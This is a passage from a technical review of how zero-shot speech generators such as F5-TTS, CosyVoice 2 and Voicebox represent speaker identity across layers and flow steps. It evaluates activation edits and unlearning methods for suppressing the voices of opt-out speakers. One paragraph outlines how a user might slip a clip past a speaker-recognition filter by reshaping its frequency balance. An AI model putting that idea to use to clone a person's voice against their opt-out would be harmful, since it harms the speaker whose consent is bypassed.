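At flow time 0, the noise reveals nothing about the speech to come. An ideal network can then only predict the average spectrogram for its conditions, $\bar x_c$, or the overall average, $\bar x_\varnothing$, when it receives none. Guidance with strength $w$ pushes every sample along the difference between the two. After a first step of length $h$,

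$$x_h = x_h^{\text{unguided}} + h\,w\,(\bar x_c - \bar x_\varnothing)$$

The shift is the same for every noise sample. CosyVoice 2's first step has length 0.29 in a two-step run and 0.01 in a ten-step run. At the usual strength, $w = 0.7$, the sample therefore moves by about 0.2 of the difference in the two-step run and less than 0.01 in the ten-step run.

Turning guidance off for only the first step raised SIM from 0.685 to 0.737, recovering 88% of the loss. To see how first-step guidance shifts the sound, Lee and Choi generated the same tokens with eight different references and looked at how the spectrogram changed with the speaker. The directions of these changes accounted for 29% of the shift's energy, 24 times their share of the difference between two noise samples. Later steps didn't undo the shift. With the noise fixed, the spectrograms from guided and unguided first steps were about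 equally far apart whether one step or 15 followed.

An early displacement can thus change the voice even though the model receives the correct reference again at every later step, which is direct evidence that early steps matter in a hybrid. The change was modest, however, since a SIM of 0.685 still indicates a similar voice. Later steps also matter, because turning guidance off for both steps recovered only 35% of the loss.

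In F5-TTS, the first steps also determine where each sound goes in the utterance. Running the early steps without guidance in an eight-step run raised word error rate from 2.33% to 6.37% and had mixed effects on speaker similarity. An edit to the early steps that altered only the voice in CosyVoice 2 might therefore garble the words in F5-TTS.

### Layers that resemble a teacher and layers that change the velocity

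TLA-SA is one of the representation alignment (REPA) methods, which train chosen layers to match a pretrained "teacher" network. In *AG-REPA*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked whether the layers that most resemble a teacher also contribute most to producing the velocity. They studied the 24-layer flow transformer of a hybrid model that generates both speech and general sounds.

To measure resemblance, they passed each layer's time-averaged activations through the same fixed projection and took the cosine similarity to the teacher's output. One teacher was Whisper, the speech recognizer, and the other was BEATs, a network for general audio. To measure a layer's effect, they skipped it and recorded how much the predicted velocity changed:

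$$\text{effect}_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert v^{\setminus k} - v \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}\right]$$

where $v^{\setminus k}$ is the velocity without layer $k$. The table lists the top three layers by each measure, for two versions of the model.

| Input tokens | Most like Whisper | Most like BEATs | Largest effect on speech velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| speech or sound tokens | 24, 18, 17 | 20, 21, 19 | 1, 9, 5 |
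| the same, alternating with BEATs tokens | 23, 22, 24 | 14, 13, 15 | 1, 2, 7 |

In both versions, the layers listed under resemblance are different from those listed under effect. Skipping layer 1 changed the speech velocity by 17% of its size in the first version and 19% in the second, while skipping the next most influential layer in each version changed it by 7% and 11%.

Zhang and colleagues used the second version to test which layers to align. They scored the results with Fréchet audio distance (FAD), which compares the statistics of generated and real audio and is lower for better output. FAD for speech was 1.84 when no intermediate layers were aligned. Aligning the three layers that most resembled the teachers reduced it to 1.68, only slightly better than the 1.75 for three random layers. Aligning the three layers with the largest effect reduced it to 1.29.

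None of this work tested for speaker information. Neither teacher was a speaker encoder, and Zhang and colleagues evaluated the speech by WER, FAD and listeners' ratings of quality, without measuring speaker similarity. A change in velocity could reflect a change in words, loudness or background noise as easily as in timbre. Skipping a layer also gives the next one an input unlike any it received in training, which may exaggerate the importance of layer 1.

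The study still weakens the case for using Li and colleagues' map to choose where to edit. CKNNA also measures resemblance to another network, and in Zhang and colleagues' model, resemblance poorly predicted which layers shaped the output. Researchers could look for layers that control the voice by repeating the skipping test and measuring the change in SIM and WER after full generation instead of the change in velocity.

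The two studies also differ on how much flow time matters. In Zhang and colleagues' model, resemblance to the teachers hardly changed between steps. Layers 1 to 3 had a strong effect throughout, while layers 6 to 12 became important mainly between $t = 0.4$ and $t = 0.7$. Yet letting the alignment vary with flow time improved speech FAD only from 1.29 to 1.28. In Li and colleagues' comparison, too, the method that adapted only to the step raised WavLM similarity by just 0.003 over no alignment, although the methods differed in other ways.

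### Attention maps in MegaTTS 3

Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) plotted the attention weights of every layer in a 1.4-billion-parameter version of the flow transformer from *MegaTTS 3*, run for eight flow steps. The transformer generates 25 continuous vectors for each second of speech, given a reference and phonemes with their rough positions in time.

According to Jiang and colleagues, the bottom layers extract features from the text and audio, the middle layers match text to speech, and the top layers refine the output. They conclude that a layer keeps the same function throughout generation because its maps looked identical from step to step.

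This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that speaker alignment varies with the step. A new frame could attend to the same reference frames with the same weights at every step and still receive different information, because the values those weights combine change as noise turns into speech.

The maps are also weak evidence of where the model copies the voice. Jiang and colleagues interpreted them by eye and didn't change any attention weights. One could test for speaker information by blocking attention from the new frames to the reference frames in one layer at a time, then measuring SIM. This test might still miss some speaker information, because a new frame can get information about the reference indirectly through other frames.

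### Comparing layers between models

The models in these studies differ in their inputs and number of layers, and two newer systems extend the range. *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) describes an 18-layer flow transformer that generates a few frames at a time. The flow transformer in *Voxtral TTS* (2026) has three layers and generates acoustic tokens one frame at a time from the backbone's hidden state.

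| Flow network | Transformer layers | Source of the words |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, hybrid | 16, in a U-Net | speech tokens |
| Li and colleagues, no language model | 9 | text |
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 | speech or sound tokens |
| MegaTTS 3, main version (339M parameters) | 24 | phonemes with rough timing |
| MegaTTS 3, version with attention maps (1.4B) | at least 27 | phonemes with rough timing |
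| F5-TTS | 22 | text |
| dots.tts | 18 | backbone hidden states |
| Voxtral TTS | 3 | backbone hidden states |

Layer 3 is near the bottom of MegaTTS 3 but is the last layer of Voxtral TTS, so layer numbers can't be compared directly across models. Converting them to fractions of total depth only partly helps, because layers at the same relative depth can have different functions. MegaTTS 3 uses its middle layers to match phonemes to speech, while the flow model in a hybrid receives tokens that are already in time order and may not need this stage. In dots.tts, every layer receives the speaker embedding through adaptive normalization, so the voice doesn't enter at a single depth.

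The results come closest to a common pattern in the last layers, which had low speaker alignment in Li and colleagues' model, little effect on the speech velocity in Zhang and colleagues' model, and a refining role in MegaTTS 3. But each result comes from a different measurement on a different model, and only the first concerns speakers. TruS chooses its layers and steps from another similarity profile, which the next section covers.

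Zhang and colleagues found that a choice of layers that works well in one model can work less well in another. In their own model, aligning layers 1 to 3 gave an FAD of 1.36, close to the 1.29 from choosing layers by effect. In F5-TTS, aligning the same three layers improved FAD only from 1.45 to 1.34, while measuring the effects again and choosing new layers lowered it to 1.15.

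## Activation edits aimed at one voice

In *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, Lee, Shin and Lee (2026) suppress a speaker's voice in F5-TTS by changing activations during generation, without changing the weights. Their method, TruS, uses a similarity profile across layers and flow steps to decide where to make the changes. It needs one recording of the speaker and no training, so an operator could act on an opt-out request immediately. The two retraining methods they compared it with took 48 and 430 hours on two GPUs.

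### From one recording to a direction

TruS edits the output of the feed-forward part of a block. Lee and colleagues chose this site because earlier work had found speaker information in the feed-forward layers of self-supervised speech models, which is only indirect evidence about F5-TTS. The method has four stages:

1. The system runs F5-TTS with one clip from each of 30 retain speakers and averages the activations, separately for every layer and flow step. Call this average $P$.
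2. It runs F5-TTS with the opt-out speaker's clip to get her activation $X$ at the same layer and step. It subtracts $P$ and scales the difference to length one.
3. It selects the layers and steps where $X$ and $P$ are least alike.
4. At those points, it subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the difference, multiplied by a strength $\alpha = 1.2$.

The second and fourth stages are

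$$S = \frac{X - P}{\lVert X - P \rVert}, \qquad X_{\text{new}} = X - \alpha\,(X \cdot S)\,S$$

Suppose activations have two dimensions, the average activation is (2, 1) and Ana's is (2, 4). The difference is (0, 3), which scales to length 1 as the direction $S$ = (0, 1). Ana's activation has a component of 4 along $S$, so the edit subtracts 1.2 × 4 = 4.8 in that direction and leaves (2, −0.8).

The edit overshoots the average, which has a value of 1 along this direction, because the formula measures Ana's activation from zero instead of from the average. It multiplies every value along $S$ by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. A centered rule, $X - ((X - P) \cdot S)\,S$, would remove only the difference from the average. The table applies both rules, with Ana's direction, to Ana and three other invented voices.

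| Voice | Activation | TruS rule | Centered rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (2, 4) | (2, −0.8) | (2, 1) |
| Bea, who sounds like Ana | (3, 3) | (3, −0.6) | (3, 1) |
| an average voice | (2, 1) | (2, −0.2) | (2, 1) |
| Ben | (1, −2) | (1, 0.4) | (1, 1) |

The TruS rule changes even a perfectly average voice, so an operator couldn't leave it on for everyone. It also doesn't erase the information along $S$. Ana's value is smaller and has the opposite sign, but it is still the most extreme of the four, and a later layer could in principle still use that information. A strength of 1 would set all four values to zero. Lee and colleagues say they chose 1.2 empirically and give no results for other strengths.

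It's also unclear how much of $S$ reflects the voice. By construction, $X$ and $P$ differ only along $S$, whether the space has two dimensions or 1,024. If the system computed $S$ from the activation it was editing, $S$ would contain everything that set that activation apart from the average, including the words, and removing it would probably garble the speech. The word error rates are low, so $S$ presumably comes from an average over time or a separate run, but the paper doesn't specify this. Even then, a direction computed from one clip can reflect Ana's mood that day or the echo of her room.

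### Selecting layers and steps

To decide where to act, TruS computes the cosine similarity $c^{(\ell,t)}$ between $X$ and $P$ at every layer $\ell$ and step $t$. It averages these over the steps to get one score per layer, $\bar c^{(\ell)}$, and sets a threshold from the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the layer scores:

$$\tau = \mu + k\sigma, \qquad \text{edit where } \bar c^{(\ell)} < \tau \ \text{ and } \ c^{(\ell,t)} < \bar c^{(\ell)}$$

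Suppose four layers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Their mean is 0.75 and their standard deviation is 0.11. With $k = -1$, the threshold is 0.64 and the rule selects one layer. With $k = 0$ it selects two, and with $k = 1$, the setting used for the main results, it selects three. A larger $k$ therefore selects more layers. The paper's text states the opposite, but its ablation is consistent with the formula, since the highest threshold gave results closest to steering every layer.

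At $k = 1$ the selection is broad. Whatever the distribution of scores, at least half of them lie below $\mu + \sigma$, or at least 11 of F5-TTS's 22 layers. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 18 do. Keeping half of the 32 steps in each of those 18 layers would leave about 290 of the 704 combinations of layer and step. The rule also requires averages over all the steps, so the system must complete a measuring run before it starts an edited one.

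A low similarity means that Ana's activation differs from the average, whatever the cause. Averaging 30 recordings blurs everything specific to one of them, so any retain speaker might show low similarity in the same layers. Lee and colleagues don't report the similarity for retain speakers. They plotted three layers and found that similarity rose over the steps in layer 20 and fell in layers 1 and 12. The fall is unsurprising, because the first layers receive nearly finished speech at late steps, and it doesn't show that those layers control the voice.

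### How far similarity falls

Lee and colleagues tested ten opt-out speakers from Emilia, the F5-TTS training corpus, and ten from LibriSpeech who were not in the training data. They used ten more speakers from CREMA-D, a collection of acted emotional speech, to check whether the edit preserves emotion.

| Opt-out speakers | SIM before | SIM after | WER before | WER after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in the training data (Emilia) | 0.657 | 0.477 | 3.36% | 3.25% |
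| unseen (LibriSpeech) | 0.668 | 0.488 | 2.03% | 3.26% |
| unseen (CREMA-D) | 0.217 | 0.131 | not reported | not reported |

SIM fell by 0.180 in both of the first two groups. These results give no evidence that training on a voice made it easier to copy or harder to suppress, though the two corpora differ in recording quality and style, which could hide a small effect. There is also no evidence here that F5-TTS stores a copy of the ten Emilia voices that the edit does not affect.

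The words survived well for the training speakers. For the unseen speakers, WER rose by more than half, though 3.26% is still low.

On CREMA-D, the edit lowered similarity to the reference's emotion only slightly, from 0.732 to 0.723. This is encouraging, but F5-TTS had hardly copied these voices before the edit (SIM 0.217), so the test can't show that emotion would survive the removal of a voice the model had copied well.

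The 0.18 fall in similarity may not mean that the edit found Ana's identity, because Zheng and colleagues' orthogonal edit in VoxCPM2 lowered similarity about as much. In dots.tts, an edit at the first backbone layer lowered similarity by 0.197 but raised WER to 47.5%. TruS's low WER rules out a breakdown of that kind, but the edit could still have caused a milder disturbance that would make any voice less recognizable. Only an equally large edit in a random direction in F5-TTS could rule that out, and Lee and colleagues didn't include one.

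The output voices for the training speakers became only slightly more random, with the score rising from 0.925 to 0.929 on a scale where 1 is the most random. Randomness matters because someone may be able to undo a predictable change. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* gives the example of a model that only shifts the pitch, which a malicious user could easily shift back.

### Whether 0.48 is still a match

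Lee and colleagues don't report a decision threshold or the share of outputs that a verifier would accept as the opt-out speaker. They name ECAPA-TDNN, a common speaker-verification network design, as their verifier. Networks of that design can give different scores depending on their training data and inputs.

Two comparisons suggest that a score of 0.48 would often still count as a match. The first comes from the same test, where a retrained model that gave nearly everyone a random voice scored 0.106 against the Emilia opt-out speakers. That is roughly what an unrelated voice should score with this verifier, so the gap between a cloned voice and an unrelated one is 0.657 − 0.106 = 0.551. TruS lowers the score by 0.180, about a third of that gap.

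Zheng and colleagues also used ECAPA-TDNN, which allows another comparison. Their best edits averaged 0.467 similarity to the intended speaker, slightly below TruS's scores for its opt-out speakers. With those edits, the verifier matched the speech to the intended person out of 30 candidates for 46 of 60 pairs, even though it compared the speech with other recordings by that person. Picking the closest of 30 voices is easier than deciding whether two recordings match, and the two versions of the network may differ. Still, speech that scores 0.48 for similarity to Ana seems closer to a weakened copy of her voice than to a stranger's.

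A score of 0.48 can't be judged against a threshold from a different verifier. *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, 2026) used a WavLM verifier with a default threshold of 0.86, and speech in another person's voice still scored about 0.63. On that scale, 0.48 would be unusually low even for two different speakers.

An average can also hide the outputs that matter most. If half of Ana's outputs scored 0.65 and half scored 0.31, the mean would be 0.48, but the higher-scoring half would be nearly as good as unedited clones. The share of outputs above a threshold with a known error rate, as in Yang and Hansen's accent experiment, would be more informative. A listening test by people who know the speaker would be too, but Lee and colleagues report neither.

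### What the choice of layers adds

If a voice were concentrated in a few layers, editing only those layers should remove it about as well as editing every layer, with less harm to the words. Lee and colleagues varied the threshold, which partly tests this.

| Layers edited | SIM, training speakers | WER | SIM, unseen speakers | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.657 | 3.36% | 0.668 | 2.03% |
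| score below $\mu - \sigma$ | 0.567 | 3.51% | 0.551 | 2.30% |
| score below $\mu$ | 0.538 | 3.35% | 0.494 | 2.81% |
| score below $\mu + \sigma$ | 0.477 | 3.25% | 0.488 | 3.26% |
| all | 0.462 | 3.71% | 0.491 | 3.12% |

For the training speakers, the chosen setting ($\mu + \sigma$) reduces suppression by 0.015 compared with editing all layers, but it also lowers WER by 0.46 percentage points. For the unseen speakers, it has no clear advantage, since SIM is 0.003 lower but WER is 0.14 points higher. The threshold $\mu$ would arguably have been a better choice for them, with nearly the same SIM and fewer word errors.

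Even the gain for training speakers may be partly chance. Lee and colleagues also increased the number of retain speakers in the average from 30 to 50, which should make the average more reliable. Yet SIM for the training speakers rose from 0.477 to 0.525 and WER from 3.25% to 3.71%. For the unseen speakers, the same change lowered WER from 3.26% to 2.35%. Changing the pool of retain speakers thus matters as much as the choice of layers, and without repeated runs it's hard to tell how much either result would vary.

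The row for $\mu - \sigma$ is the best evidence for localization. If the scores followed a bell-shaped distribution, only three or four of the 22 layers would score that low. Editing the layers selected at this threshold achieved 46% of the full reduction in SIM for the training speakers and 66% for the unseen ones. But the paper doesn't give the number of layers selected, and editing any three or four layers might work as well. Staniszewski and colleagues tested music generators by steering only the layers they had not selected. Lee and colleagues didn't try this, so their results are compatible with a voice concentrated in a few layers or spread across many.

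### Steering emotion in the same models

*EmoSteer-TTS* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses similar arithmetic to change emotion in F5-TTS, E2 TTS and CosyVoice 2. It subtracts the average activation for neutral speech from the average for emotional speech, such as angry speech. The 6,900 recordings came from many speakers, so averaging should cancel out most of what is individual about each voice. TruS compares a single clip with an average, which keeps everything individual about that clip.

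The emotional difference is a sequence of vectors, one per position in time. Xie and colleagues tried each vector in turn as an edit and let an emotion recognizer judge the output. They kept the 200 positions that worked best and combined them into a weighted average $\hat s$. To add an emotion, they add a multiple of $\hat s$ to the activations. To erase one, they use

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \beta\,(\hat s \cdot x)\,\hat s, \qquad \beta = 2.5$$

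and then restore the activation's original length. Apart from that last step, this is the subtraction TruS uses. The larger strength needn't overshoot further, because $\hat s$ can be shorter than length one.

Adding emotion had little effect on speaker similarity in F5-TTS but a larger effect in E2 TTS. In the table, "new corpora" are those that Xie and colleagues didn't use to compute the directions.

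| Model | SIM unsteered | SIM steered | SIM steered, new corpora | WER unsteered | WER steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 2.14% | 2.79% |
| E2 TTS | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 2.71% | 3.28% |

In F5-TTS, an emotion edit barely changes measured identity, and an identity edit barely changes measured emotion. This suggests the model represents the two in fairly separate directions, which is what an operator would want. But SIM would not detect the loss of a speaker's habitual rhythm or melody. SIM also falls further in E2 TTS, a close relative of F5-TTS, so the separation can't be assumed. And Xie and colleagues' main results include no speaker similarity scores for erasure, the operation most like TruS.

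Their tests of layers and steps are more systematic than those of TruS. Steering layers 8 to 14 changed emotion slightly more than steering layers 1 to 7, and steering layers 15 to 22 was less effective. Steering five layers spread across the whole depth (1, 6, 11, 16 and 21) had a much larger effect than steering any of these blocks. A broad selection also suppressed voices best in TruS. For both emotion and speaker identity, spreading the edit seems to work better than concentrating it in one place.

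Steering only the first 11 of F5-TTS's 32 steps had little effect on emotion, while steering the middle or late steps had more. The comparison is biased toward late steps because, with the model's usual spacing, the first 11 steps cover only 14% of the path from noise to speech and the steps from 22 onward cover nearly half. An edit that changed the velocity equally at every step would therefore move the output more than three times as far during the late steps as during the first 11. The result doesn't contradict the evidence from CosyVoice 2 that early steps affect the speaker.

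### Steering toward another person

Zheng and colleagues' edits in VoxCPM2 specify a replacement voice, whereas TruS only pushes an activation away from Ana's side of the average. Editing at the first layer reduced similarity to the original speaker from about 0.64 to 0.173 without raising WER. Listeners rated the speech only 0.12 points less natural on a scale from −3 to +3. The models differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the first-layer edit removes much more of the original voice than TruS does.

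A stronger edit isn't necessarily better. On 25 pairs of speakers, the edit raised similarity to the new speaker by 0.387 at normal strength, 0.186 at half strength, 0.302 at twice the strength, and 0.342 at five times the strength.

An operator who knows that a clip is Ana's could get nearly the same result more simply by giving the model Ben's clip instead of patching in Ben's activations.

### The edit depends on recognizing the speaker

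TruS also requires the operator to know who is speaking in the reference clip. The system keeps a pool of embeddings of opt-out speakers and steers only when the clip belongs to one of them. For everyone else, F5-TTS runs as usual, so the retain speakers' scores in Lee and colleagues' results, a SIM of 0.678 and a WER of 1.95%, are those of the original model.

Retain voices are therefore safe by construction if recognition is perfect, but this does not show whether the edit itself can distinguish Ana from other people. If the system computes $S$ from the incoming clip, the edit would suppress whoever was speaking, and all of the selectivity would come from the recognizer.

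A service that can recognize Ana can also refuse the request or replace her clip with a stranger's. Lertpetchpun and colleagues tested replacement in StyleTTS 2, another zero-shot generator, with one opt-out speaker from the training data and two recognition methods. In the table, AUC is the probability that a random output for a retain speaker has a higher SIM to its reference than a random output for the opt-out speaker. At 0.5, the two groups are indistinguishable by SIM.

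| Recognition | SIM, retain speakers | SIM, opt-out speaker | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| WavLM verifier, threshold 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| perfect | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.90 |

With perfect recognition, replacement lowers the opt-out speaker's SIM to the level of a stranger and leaves word error rates about the same. TruS leaves SIM well above that level, so its advantage over replacement is most likely that it keeps the emotion and delivery of the original clip. Someone who wants a stranger to read the text in Ana's tone might value that, but a service that only has to stop cloning Ana wouldn't need it.

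Lertpetchpun and colleagues object that TruS, like any check on uploaded clips, offers no protection once a model's weights are public, as F5-TTS's are.

### Similar voices and recognition errors

The recognizer was unreliable in the middle row of the table. Similarity fell as far for retain speakers as for the opt-out speaker, so the filter must have replaced nearly everyone's clip. Lertpetchpun and colleagues used the verifier's default threshold and counted a clip as a match if it resembled *any* utterance by the opt-out speaker. Each additional utterance gives another chance of a false match. If a stranger has a 1% chance of matching a single utterance, and the chances are independent, the chance of matching at least one of 100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Comparing each clip with one averaged embedding per person, at a stricter threshold, should work much better.

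Even when only one speaker has opted out, a small verifier error rate can affect many people, because most requests don't use her voice. Suppose one request in 10,000 uses the voice of Ana, who has opted out, and the verifier wrongly matches 1% of other voices to hers. For each request that uses Ana's voice, the service would also alter about 100 that use other people's. A higher threshold would spare most of those but miss more of Ana's own clips, and the service would fully clone her voice from each clip it missed. The same arithmetic applies to each speaker added to the opt-out list.

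The people most often mistaken for Ana will be those who sound like her, such as her sister. Using a weak verifier, Lertpetchpun and colleagues compared speech cloned from each of 15 speakers with the averaged embeddings of the other 14. The closest of the 14 scored 0.91 on average, above the threshold of 0.86. The speech scored only 0.88 against its own reference, though that comparison used a single clip, which tends to lower the score.

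The effect on the sister then depends on how TruS gets its direction. If it uses her own clip, the edit suppresses her voice as strongly as it would Ana's. If it uses a stored clip of Ana, the effect depends on how similar the two voices are. In the two-dimensional example, Bea's value along Ana's direction went from 3 to −0.6, nearly as large a change as Ana's. Lee and colleagues report no tests of either case and no error rates for recognition.

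Someone could also deliberately try to get Ana's clip past the recognizer. Carbonneau and colleagues found that verifiers are sensitive to frequency balance, so a user might filter the clip, have the generator copy the filtered voice, and reverse the filter on the output. Success would depend on the verifier and on how faithfully the generator copies the filtered voice.

*Inference-Time Target Speaker Unlearning in LLM-Based Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes a speech recognition system with a trained gate of this kind, which keeps opt-out speakers' words out of transcripts. A small network compares each short frame of audio with stored embeddings of the opt-out speakers, and the better the match, the more strongly the system suppresses the content. Training includes voice samples of people who don't appear in the recording, so the network learns when not to react. The rest of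 the model stays frozen. A speech generator could use a similar graded gate to apply a weaker edit when the match is uncertain. A mistaken match would then change Ana's sister's voice less, but an uncertain match to Ana herself would leave more of her voice in the output.

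## Weight edits aimed at one voice

An edit to a model's weights remains in place when the developer publishes them, whereas anyone who downloads the weights can leave out TruS or a check on uploaded clips. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* introduced the first such edits for zero-shot generators in 2025. The researchers trained a 24-layer Voicebox on LibriHeavy, which has about 50,000 hours of audiobooks by some 7,000 readers, and chose ten of those readers as opt-out speakers. The ten had an average of about 20 minutes of speech each.

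The edited model must copy a retain speaker's voice from a clip as well as it did before the edit. When it receives Ana's clip, it must speak the requested text clearly in a different voice that cannot be traced to her.

### Leaving the speaker out of training

Retraining from scratch without the unwanted data, which unlearning research usually treats as the gold standard, fails for voices. A Voicebox retrained without the ten opt-out speakers still copied them with a SIM of 0.687, compared with 0.708 for the original. Further training the original on only the retain speakers gave 0.675. Lee and colleagues, who developed TruS, found that this further training had even less effect on F5-TTS. After 52 hours on two GPUs, SIM fell only from 0.657 to 0.656 for opt-out speakers, but from 0.678 to 0.654 for retain speakers.

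Infilling trains the network to match the surrounding voice, whoever is speaking, so training on other people maintains its ability to copy Ana. Leaving her out of the training data only makes her another unseen speaker, and F5-TTS copies unseen speakers about as well as those it was trained on.

*Do Not Mimic My Voice* also tested two ways of penalizing the model for reproducing opt-out speakers. The first reversed the training gradient on their recordings, which lowered SIM to 0.402 for opt-out speakers but also to 0.437 for retain speakers. The second pushed the model's predictions for opt-out clips away from those of the original model. This lowered SIM to 0.179, but WER reached 47% because the output was mostly noise. Broken speech satisfies both penalties because neither limits how far the model moves or gives it anything else to produce.

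### A new target for opt-out clips

Sample-guided unlearning (SGU) uses another person's recording as the training target. It joins a clip of Ana to a clip of a random retain speaker, such as Ben, hides all of Ben's part, and trains the model to fill it in. The model receives the text of both clips but only Ana's audio, and the loss measures how far its output is from Ben's recording.

These examples differ from Voicebox's usual training because the gap covers a whole clip and has audio on only one side. Hiding a stretch in the middle would give the model audio on both sides but could teach it unnatural changes of tempo and rhythm. After enough SGU examples in which the visible and hidden speech belong to different people, the model could also start to ignore references in general, not only the intended ones.

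Teacher-guided unlearning (TGU) uses the original model to produce the target. Voicebox can speak a text without any reference, and its voice then depends on the random noise it starts from. For an opt-out recording $x^f$ with text $y$, a frozen copy of the original model speaks $y$ in this way, which gives $\bar x$. The model in training sees part of Ana's recording and has to fill the gap with the matching part of $\bar x$. In simplified form,

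$$w_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\bar x, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert m \odot \big[(\bar x - x_0) - v_\theta(w_t, t, y, x^f_{\text{visible}})\big] \big\rVert^2$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$$

where $m$ marks the hidden frames and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is Voicebox's ordinary loss on retain speakers. The researchers set $\lambda = 0.2$, which gives forgetting the larger weight, although only about one training sample in five comes from an opt-out speaker.

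For any given $w_t$, the loss is lowest when the model predicts the average of $\bar x - x_0$. The teacher did not receive Ana's clip, so this average is close to what the original model would predict from the text alone. TGU therefore trains the model to behave as if it had received no reference, but only for Ana's clips.

Both methods let the optimizer change any weight in the flow network, without first locating where the network encodes the voice. Voicebox sets the length of each phoneme with a separate duration predictor. These losses don't apply to the predictor, so any timing habits it copies from Ana's clip could survive the edit.

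### Random voices and the spk-ZRF score

A fixed substitute voice would be simpler to specify, but less safe. If the model always produced the same voice from Ana's clips, anyone who noticed the pattern could trace speech in that voice to her, or train a converter to undo the change. The substitute might also resemble a real person, who would then seem to be saying what users had typed for Ana. TGU and SGU avoid this by changing the target from one example to the next.

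To measure randomness, *Do Not Mimic My Voice* introduced speaker-zero retrain forgetting (spk-ZRF). For each test clip, it compares the edited model's output with speech that the original model generates from the same text without a reference. A speaker-verification network turns the two outputs into embeddings, and a softmax turns these into lists of positive numbers that sum to one, $p_i$ and $q_i$. The score is

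$$\text{spk-ZRF} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{JSD}(p_i, q_i), \qquad \mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,\tfrac{p+q}{2}\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\tfrac{p+q}{2}\big)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. A score near 1 is supposed to mean that the voices are as random as those the original model invents.

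However, the score doesn't measure whether the edited model's outputs vary, because it never compares them with one another. Suppose there are only two voices, Ana's with the embedding (1, 0) and Ben's with (0, 1), and the original model uses each voice half the time when it has no reference. The table gives the score for four ways of responding to Ana's clips.

| Output for Ana's clips | Average divergence | spk-ZRF |
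|---|---|---|
| always Ana | 0.055 | 0.945 |
| always Ben | 0.055 | 0.945 |
| Ana or Ben at random | 0.055 | 0.945 |
| always a blend, (0.5, 0.5) | 0.029 | 0.971 |

The score doesn't distinguish a perfect copy of Ana from a fixed substitute or a random choice. The fixed blend scores highest because it lies between the voices it's compared with.

Real scores show the same weakness. The unedited Voicebox scored 0.846 on opt-out speakers even though it copied them well, and TGU raised this only to 0.871. The unedited F5-TTS already scored 0.925. A more direct test would be to generate many outputs from one clip and compare them with each other. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* offers some evidence of this kind in its t-SNE plots, where outputs for eight opt-out speakers mixed together instead of clustering by speaker.

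### The original results on Voicebox

The researchers also varied the number of speakers removed.

| Speakers removed | SGU: SIM opt-out | SGU: SIM retain | TGU: SIM opt-out | TGU: SIM retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.708 | 0.649 | 0.708 | 0.649 |
| 1 | 0.173 | 0.586 | 0.164 | 0.624 |
| 3 | 0.209 | 0.566 | 0.159 | 0.626 |
| 10 | 0.194 | 0.523 | 0.169 | 0.631 |

With the same verifier, pairs of real recordings averaged 0.66 for one speaker and 0.09 for two different speakers. TGU's outputs for opt-out speakers score about as low as recordings of two different people, while scores for retain speakers drop little. SGU suppresses the opt-out voices nearly as well but harms the other voices more as the opt-out list grows. The results aren't entirely comparable, because the ten-speaker models seem to have trained for 145,000 steps and the others for 10,000. WER stayed below 3% throughout.

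Listeners' ratings were consistent with SIM. Twenty-five people rated the similarity between opt-out clips and the resulting speech at 4.44 before TGU and 1.28 after it, on a scale from 1 to 5. They were asked to consider background noise and acoustic conditions as well as the speaker, so part of the drop may come from losing the original recording's noise and acoustics. They also rated the quality of TGU's speech for these clips 0.45 points lower than the original model's, on a scale from −3 to +3.

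The result depends slightly on the guidance setting. Turning guidance off raised SIM for opt-out speakers from 0.169 to 0.265, so the edited model still responds a little to Ana's audio. Guidance usually has the opposite effect in CosyVoice 2, where it strengthens the voice.

An edit that recognized Ana only roughly would also suppress people who sound like her. To test for this, the researchers selected retain speakers' clips that scored above 0.40 against at least one opt-out clip. On these, the original model reached a SIM of 0.637, TGU 0.622 and SGU 0.411. Using the same verifier on real recordings, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference* that pairs from different speakers typically scored at most 0.32 and pairs from the same speaker at least 0.46. The selected clips were therefore unusually close to an opt-out voice,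 yet TGU barely lowered SIM on them. This is good evidence that the edit can separate similar speakers, though neither study tested siblings.

### The re-implementation on F5-TTS

Lee and colleagues adapted the published code for both methods to F5-TTS and tested it on the same ten Emilia speakers used for TruS. SGU again made the opt-out voices unrecognizable, but TGU no longer did.

| Method | Voicebox: SIM opt-out | Voicebox: SIM retain | F5-TTS: SIM opt-out | F5-TTS: SIM retain |
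|---|---|---|---|---|
| unedited | 0.708 | 0.649 | 0.657 | 0.678 |
| further training on retain speakers | 0.675 | 0.658 | 0.656 | 0.654 |
| SGU | 0.194 | 0.523 | 0.106 | 0.290 |
| TGU | 0.169 | 0.631 | 0.510 | 0.549 |

The two models' scores come from different verifiers, so only the pattern of results is comparable. In F5-TTS, SGU removed most of the model's ability to clone any speaker. TGU lowered similarity by 0.147 for opt-out speakers and 0.129 for retain speakers, so it affected both groups almost equally. It also raised the opt-out speakers' WER from 3.36% to 4.03%.

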